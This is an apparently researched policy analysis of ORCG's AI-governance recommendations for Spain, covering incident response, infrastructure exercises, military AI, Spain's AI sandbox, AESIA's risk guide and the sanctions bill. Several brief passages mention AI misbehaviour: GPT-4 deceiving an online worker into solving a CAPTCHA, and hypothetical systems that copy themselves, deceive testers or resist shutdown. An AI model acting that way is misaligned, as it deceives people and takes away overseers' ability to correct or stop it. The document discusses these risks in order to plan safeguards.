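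The laboratory finds the fault, and AESIA orders a withdrawal. The seller switches off its cloud service the same day. But nine plants run copies on local computers, because their operators keep control systems off the internet, and the seller's records list only six of them. The contractor has also given its retrained version to a sister company in Portugal. Someone must find each copy and remove it by hand. Each plant also needs staff who still know how to set the dose themselves, or the withdrawal will cause a new emergency. The kind of plan Siegmann wanted would have covered both problems.

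AESIA then records the case without names, as a wrong dose after a sensor change. A company that makes software for gas networks might read the entry and add a check on its own sensors. But if it has to wait for the annual report, the warning could come almost a year late. An incident database would therefore need a way to send urgent alerts, a feature ORCG did not describe.

### Simulated attacks on power stations

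Someone could also cause such an incident deliberately. ORCG cited BlackEnergy, malicious software that helped cut off electricity in part of Ukraine, and the 2023 attack on Barcelona's Hospital Clínic, in which criminals seized the hospital's data and demanded a ransom. ORCG expected AI to make such attacks easier and larger.

ORCG wanted Spain's Joint Cyberspace Command, the armed forces' body for operations in computer networks, to lead exercises with the relevant ministries. These would look for weaknesses that someone could exploit with AI's help. One exercise might simulate an attack on power stations, with the government office for industrial safety taking part. ORCG took other scenarios from a British report, including the release of a virus and a long internet outage.

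The Command is a questionable choice of leader. Beatriz García del Pozo of INCIBE told ORCG that the Command protects defence networks and the National Cryptologic Centre protects public institutions, which leaves citizens and private companies to INCIBE. Private companies run most of Spain's power stations, so INCIBE would be the natural partner. ORCG also did not name CNPIC, the interior ministry's centre for protecting critical infrastructure. The military can't test a real plant without the owner's cooperation, though it may know more about how a hostile state would attack.

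ORCG did not say how often the exercises should take place or who would have to fix the weaknesses. One of its own interviewees, Samuel Hilton of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had stressed that national exercises need clear responsibility and a system of audits, as well as a government plan for managing risks.

Hilton also discussed national risk registers, the lists governments keep of dangers to the whole country. He thought governments often identify and present these risks poorly, and don't always make someone responsible for acting on the ones they identify correctly. Because politicians mostly deal with whatever is in the news, he advised describing AI risks concretely and avoiding science fiction.

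ORCG published this advice, but none of its nine recommendations is to add AI to Spain's list of national risks or to make a minister responsible for it. The infrastructure exercises, its most concrete proposal on national security, take up only one short paragraph.

### Military AI

The request for guidance on military AI is even less specific. ORCG accepted that the Act would exclude purely military systems, since the EU has little authority over defence. But it wanted guidelines for applying international humanitarian law, which limits how armies may fight, to military uses of AI. It did not say which Spanish body should write them.

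ORCG was most worried about weapons that select and attack targets without human involvement. If such a weapon kills civilians, it may be impossible to say who is legally responsible. The weapon may also misread its surroundings, especially if an enemy tries to deceive it. ORCG wanted Spain and the EU to keep pushing for a ban, which the European Parliament had supported in 2018.

It also wanted governments to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. In 1983, a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight for an intercontinental missile, and the officer on duty decided to wait for more evidence. An automated system in his place might have started a war. Spain has no nuclear weapons, so it can only try to persuade the countries that do.

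ORCG asked lawmakers not to let the military exception create unnecessary loopholes, but they widened it in the adopted Act to also cover systems used exclusively for defence or national security, whoever operates them. Ibán García del Blanco, the member of the European Parliament whom ORCG interviewed, thought separate rules on military AI were inevitable and expected the Commission to propose some, as it had promised.

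### AI in Spain's security planning

Spain's 2021 National Security Strategy names 16 risks and threats, including terrorism, pandemics, disinformation and weaknesses in cyberspace, but AI is not one of them. In 2026, members of parliament called for a new strategy. Their list of what it should protect includes critical infrastructure, data and energy, but also has no separate entry for AI.

That request comes from the same Cortes Generales report on cyber threats. Members of the Cortes heard 23 witnesses behind closed doors between October 2024 and February 2026, including the heads of INCIBE and the Joint Cyberspace Command and managers from Telefónica and Google Cloud. The witness list includes nobody from ORCG or AESIA.

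The witnesses described AI mainly as a tool for criminals and hostile states. It can produce ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until they pay) within hours, write personalised fraudulent messages and imitate a voice in seconds. It also helps defenders, and some witnesses said that automated analysis had cut the time needed to investigate an incident by almost 80%. Their testimony covers much of what ORCG said about human attackers but leaves out the possibility that an AI system could cause harm while pursuing its own goals. The emphasis on human attackers is understandable, since prosecutors reported that 83.4% of the cybercrime cases they opened were scams.

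The planned register of AI in critical infrastructure is closer to ORCG's concerns. The Act requires companies to register such systems nationally instead of in the EU's public database, presumably because a public list would help attackers. The Spanish bill would create the register and make failing to register a serious offence. The Agencia Española de Protección de Datos found the exceptions confusing, especially for providers who decide their own system is not high-risk. The register would still give the state a first list of AI systems that help run power, water or traffic. The organisers of ORCG's exercises could use it to choose targets, although a list of products may not show every plant that uses them.

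### Is general AI decades away?

ORCG wanted Spain to prepare for autonomous systems partly because it thought they might arrive soon. It cited a 2019 survey of more than 300 researchers who, by ORCG's account, on average gave even odds of human-level AI by 2036. ORCG defined "human-level" as machines together being able to do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the average person could in 2019. It also cited a test in which GPT-4 persuaded an online worker to solve a puzzle designed to keep out machines. Hobbhahn believed that models were getting close to dangerous abilities and that developers should already take strict precautions, such as making sure they can switch a system off.

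ORCG had weaker evidence for its suggestion that an AI system might break into nearby devices without an internet connection by copying their signals. It cited a 2002 experiment in which a program designing an electronic circuit accidentally produced a radio receiver. The circuit picked up signals from nearby computers but did not take control of anything.

The Spanish government expects slower progress, and *HispanIA 2040*, its report on the country's future with AI, puts general AI decades away. Several of ORCG's own interviewees also gave reasons not to assume fast progress. Pablo Villalobos of Epoch expected developers to run short of data, and perhaps of money even sooner. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor in Valencia, thought that AI needed new ideas and was unlikely to discover new laws of physics in the short term. Lawrence Chan of the Alignment Research Center said in 2023 that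 models were still far from important thresholds. Such forecasts can quickly become outdated. Villalobos also considered self-driving cars unlikely within a decade, but driverless taxis now carry passengers in several American and Chinese cities.

However, Spain's security planners don't need to settle when general AI will arrive. ORCG was concerned about systems that have advanced abilities, make plans and understand their surroundings well enough to carry them out. Such a system could copy itself or resist a shutdown without matching people at most jobs. Even if general AI is decades away, Spain could need a way to withdraw one of these systems much sooner.

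## What AESIA and the sandbox did

ORCG wanted the sandbox to go beyond the AI Act's requirements, and hoped that companies and officials would use it to practise outside audits, red teaming and incident collection. The sandbox turned out to be narrower. It helped prepare 11 high-risk systems for the Act and produced a set of guides for everyone else. SEDIA ran the programme, and AESIA supported it.

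### From the decree to the diplomas

Spain presented the sandbox in June 2022, when the AI Act was still a draft, so the programme needed its own legal basis. The consumer federation CECU (2023) commented on the draft decree in May 2023, and the competition authority CNMC gave its opinion in July in *Informe sobre el PRD que establece un entorno controlado de pruebas* (2023). The government issued the final version, Royal Decree 817/2023, on 8 November. The decree admitted high-risk systems, general-purpose systems and foundation models to the sandbox. AESIA's statute, which the BOE had published in September, also provided for test environments for both high-risk and general-purpose systems.

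The first call for applicants came more than a year later and was narrower. In December 2024, the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service (2024) announced that every application had to include a high-risk system. Up to 12 systems would take part for a year. Their developers would receive training and advice on the Act, work out what they had to change, and then have their compliance checked.

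The ministry received 44 applications and chose 12 in April 2025, aiming for variety. *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) lists them. Two concern work, one ranking applicants on the job site InfoJobs and the other matching freelancers with projects. Two use biometrics, one to check the age of people buying tobacco from vending machines and one to recognise faces in crowds. The others assess credit risk, process transcripts of emergency calls in Galicia, monitor transport infrastructure, protect data flows in an electricity network, answer questions from Airbus operators, help people with sleep problems, telephone patients to check on their health, and estimate the risk of diabetes or obesity. The ministry did not list education, border control or the courts among the sectors, although the Act treats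 all three as high-risk.

Eleven systems finished the sandbox, and their developers received diplomas on 12 June 2026. *El Gobierno concluye con éxito el primer Sandbox de inteligencia artificial* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026) does not say which system dropped out or why. It also calls the last phase "support" for compliance, which sounds milder than the check announced in 2024.

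The guides came out six months before the programme ended, so this first version can't contain everything the participants learned. *El Gobierno facilita a las empresas guías de apoyo* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2025) announced them on 11 December 2025. It listed two introductory guides, thirteen on technical requirements such as data governance and cybersecurity, and a set of checklists. AESIA puts the total at 16, presumably because it counts the checklists as a guide.

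AESIA expects the Commission to base its own guides on the Spanish ones. ORCG had hoped for this kind of influence, but it also means that any weaknesses in the Spanish guides could spread.

### General-purpose models and a moving law

Toni Lorente had warned that the sandbox would teach little about general-purpose systems unless it tested the rules on some. The warning has largely come true, because no participant brought a general-purpose model of its own. The closest case is Airbus, whose assistant uses Google's Gemini to answer questions about a document of operating instructions. Officials could use this case to study what a company needs to know about someone else's model before building a product on it, but they could not learn much about how Google, which did not take part, tests Gemini for dangerous abilities or protects it from theft.

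The gap matters less than it would have in 2023, because the Commission now supervises the models themselves. AESIA will mostly encounter them inside products like the Airbus assistant. Still, the assistant is one clear case out of 12, and AESIA will probably see such products increasingly often.

Ricardo Baeza-Yates worried instead that Spain would waste time and money trying out rules that might still change. The delays partly solved this problem, because the Act had been law for months by the time the companies started. But by then the three years planned for the whole project had almost passed.

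| Date | Sandbox | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | Spain and the Commission present it | Draft under negotiation |
| November 2023 | Royal decree | Political agreement a month away |
| June 2024 | No participants yet | EU adopts the Act |
| April 2025 | 12 systems selected | High-risk duties due from August 2026 |
| December 2025 | Guides published | Postponement under discussion |
| June 2026 | 11 systems finish | Postponement agreed |
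| July 2026 | Programme over | EU adopts the postponement |

The EU changed the law again on 8 July 2026, less than a month after the diplomas, when it adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments meant to simplify the Act. Congreso de los Diputados' *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026), a background file for members of parliament, identifies it as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. The duties for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also amends the EU's regulation on machinery, the category under which Airbus took part.

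The guides say they will need updating after the Omnibus. The guide on risk management, dated December 2025, also contains a reference left over from an older draft of the Act. It says that risk management also concerns certain general-purpose systems, and refers to an article on the requirements for them. The Council's 2022 version of the Act had an article with that title, but the adopted Act does not.

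Baeza-Yates was therefore right that some early work on a law is wasted. But most of what the companies practised remains useful, because the Act still requires them to manage risks, keep records and arrange human supervision. The postponement also helps them, because it gives them at least 17 months between the closing event and the deadline instead of seven weeks.

### Which risks count, and how much is enough

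ORCG wanted the sandbox to concentrate on risk management, the recommendation that is easiest to compare with what Spain produced. Article 9 of the AI Act, which has the same number in the draft and adopted versions, requires providers of high-risk systems to identify "known and foreseeable" risks and reduce them to an acceptable level. ORCG objected that the draft did not explain which risks count, how hard a company must look for them, or when the remaining risk is low enough. It proposed that AESIA decide how much effort was enough until European standards were ready, and that Spain then include the best practices in its reports to the EU.

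ORCG suggested that companies look for risks with red teaming and with failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which safety engineers have used for decades. In FMEA, a team goes through a system part by part and asks how each part could fail and what would happen if it did. In the common version, the team scores each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it is likely to occur and how hard it is to detect. They multiply the three scores and start with the failure that scores highest.

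Suppose a system doses insulin for a diabetic patient. If its glucose sensor slowly becomes inaccurate, the harm is severe (9), the fault is fairly rare (3) and hardly anyone would notice it (8), so it scores 9 × 3 × 8 = 216. A dead battery might be as harmful and as rare, but it sets off an alarm at once, so it scores only 9 × 3 × 1 = 27. (The scores are invented.) FMEA is good at finding faults in components but less good at finding harm that someone could do with a system that works perfectly, so it makes sense to combine it with red teaming.

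AESIA's risk management guide (2025) is practical, and a small company could follow it with a spreadsheet. It isn't binding, and it leaves much to a European standard still in draft. It only partly answers ORCG's three questions.

The guide repeats the Act's wording on which risks count. Its glossary defines "threat", "vulnerability" and "risk appetite", but not "known" or "foreseeable". The guide instead describes a procedure in which a company lists the parts of its system, thinks of threats to each one, and writes down the harm that could follow. For example, the training data for software that recommends employees for promotion might contain too few people from one group, which could lead the software to discriminate against them. The guide provides long lists of components and common risks to start from, but it says the result depends on how well the company knows the setting where its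 system will be used. A company that knows little will therefore list few risks, so ORCG's worry that developers could plead ignorance remains.

Article 9 of the adopted Act also limits the list to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's design or by supplying technical information.

Under the guide's principle of proportionality, how thoroughly a company works may depend on its needs and resources. It can weigh a safety measure against its cost, though it must pay special attention to health, safety and fundamental rights. The guide sets no minimum level of effort. It suggests ways to measure progress, but many are simple counts, such as the number of risks identified or experts involved, so a company could score well by listing many trivial risks while missing a serious one.

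The guide is much more concrete about acceptable risk. The company chooses a "risk appetite", the highest risk score it will tolerate. In the guide's example, the score is probability (1 to 3) multiplied by impact (1 to 5), so the maximum is 15, and the company sets its limit at 4. A leak of employees' personal data has a probability of 3 and an impact of 4, which gives a score of 12. Restricting access to the data lowers the score to 4, so the company may accept the risk without reducing it further.

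This is clear, but the result depends heavily on numbers the company picks. With a limit of 4, it can never accept a risk of critical impact, since even an improbable one scores 5 × 1 = 5. If it raises the limit to 5, it can accept every such risk it considers improbable, whether the odds are one in fifty or one in a million. The scale also ranks a very likely minor harm (2 × 3 = 6) above an improbable critical one (5), which is the wrong way round for an organisation concerned with rare catastrophes. The guide says the limit should be very low for something like an insulin system, but it calls the scoring qualitative and subjective.

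A court might also reject the guide's approach to reducing risk. The Act requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks they have found as far as is technically feasible, but the guide lets the company in its example stop once it reaches its own limit, even if another cheap measure would reduce the risk further.

The guide does not recommend red teaming or FMEA. Its formula leaves out FMEA's score for how hard a failure is to detect, although a hidden fault in an AI system can affect thousands of decisions before anyone notices. It suggests related measures, including tests in simulated environments and training on deliberately misleading examples, and refers readers to a separate guide for cyberattacks. Its list of common risks includes badly specified systems and excessive automation, but not systems that deceive their testers or resist being switched off. That omission is reasonable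 for software that ranks job applicants, but ORCG was writing with much more capable systems in mind, and no participant had entered one in the sandbox.

### Helping companies and supervising them

A common objection to sandboxes is that they encourage regulatory capture, in which a supervisor comes to share the views of the companies it supervises. Officials spend months helping a company and may later have to fine it. Spain's arrangement adds to this concern. SEDIA ran the sandbox and appointed its expert advisers, and its head, María González Veracruz, presented the diplomas. Under AESIA's statute, the head of SEDIA is also AESIA's president. If a system from the sandbox later harms someone, an agency under the same leadership may have to investigate it.

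Risto Uuk had warned ORCG about "safety-washing", in which companies advertise their work on safety without doing much. Companies can use a government diploma for this, whatever the quality of their work. But supervisors who have never seen a real system from the inside are easy to fool. The data protection agency, the Bank of Spain and the aviation safety agency were also involved, which makes it harder for companies to succeed by winning over a single official.

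Lorente told ORCG that the sandbox's legitimacy would depend on including everyone with an interest in it. The risk management guide credits the participants, technical consultants, likely supervisors and an expert group. It does not mention consumer organisations, trade unions or the people assessed by these systems. CECU gave its views on the decree, but people identified in a crowd by facial recognition have at least as much at stake as the company that sells the software.

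The sandbox was also less transparent than it could have been. The ministry named the participants and published the guides, but its announcements omit any faults the companies found, any changes they made, and what compliance cost. ORCG had expected the annual reports to the EU to cover how well different approaches worked and how much they cost. Without this information, other countries that copy Spain's checklists can't tell which requirements gave companies the most trouble.

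### AESIA and the bill that would give it teeth

AESIA plans to publicise the guides and open new calls for sandboxes. It is less clear how much supervision it can carry out. In its announcements about the sandbox and the new AI bill, the ministry gives no figures for AESIA's staff or budget and mentions no inspections, fines or laboratory for testing models. The risk management guide comes with a spreadsheet and a questionnaire that companies fill in themselves, rather than the automatic analysis software that ORCG had welcomed.

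One reason for the lack of fines is that, although AESIA's statute allows it to impose penalties, Spanish law requires an act of parliament to define the offences and set the amounts. The government approved a bill to do this on 26 May 2026. According to *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital y de la Función Pública, 2026), the most serious offences would carry fines of up to 35 million euros or 7% of turnover, and the least serious up to 500,000 euros or 0.5%. Companies could pay less if they paid early or corrected the problem, and the authorities would take the size of small firms into account.

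The bill would make AESIA the main supervisor for uses such as hiring, education and biometrics, together with the data protection agency and the governing body of the judiciary. AESIA would also be the single point of contact for questions about supervision. But products that already have a supervisor, such as machinery, toys, vehicles and medical devices, would keep it. Other authorities would therefore be the main supervisors for at least four of the 12 systems in the sandbox: the Airbus assistant and the three medical products.

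AESIA would run the national sandbox that the Act requires. Other supervisors could set up their own, and the authorities that protect fundamental rights would have to take part in all of them. This partly addresses the complaint about who was missing from the first sandbox. The bill also goes beyond the Act by creating an inventory of the AI systems that the central government uses in administrative procedures, including those that are not high-risk.

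Parliament sent the bill to its economy committee on 8 June 2026 and had not passed it by August. As an organic law, the bill needs an absolute majority in the Congress of Deputies. Spain set up its agency before any other member state, but Italy passed a national AI law in September 2025, and Germany passed its law implementing the Act in July 2026.

The delay may do little harm for high-risk systems, because the duties covering them don't start until December 2027. But the Act's bans have applied since February 2025, and the Omnibus adds a ban, proposed by Spain, on systems that generate sexual deepfakes. Until the bill passes, AESIA has no Spanish list of offences under which to fine a company that breaks the bans.
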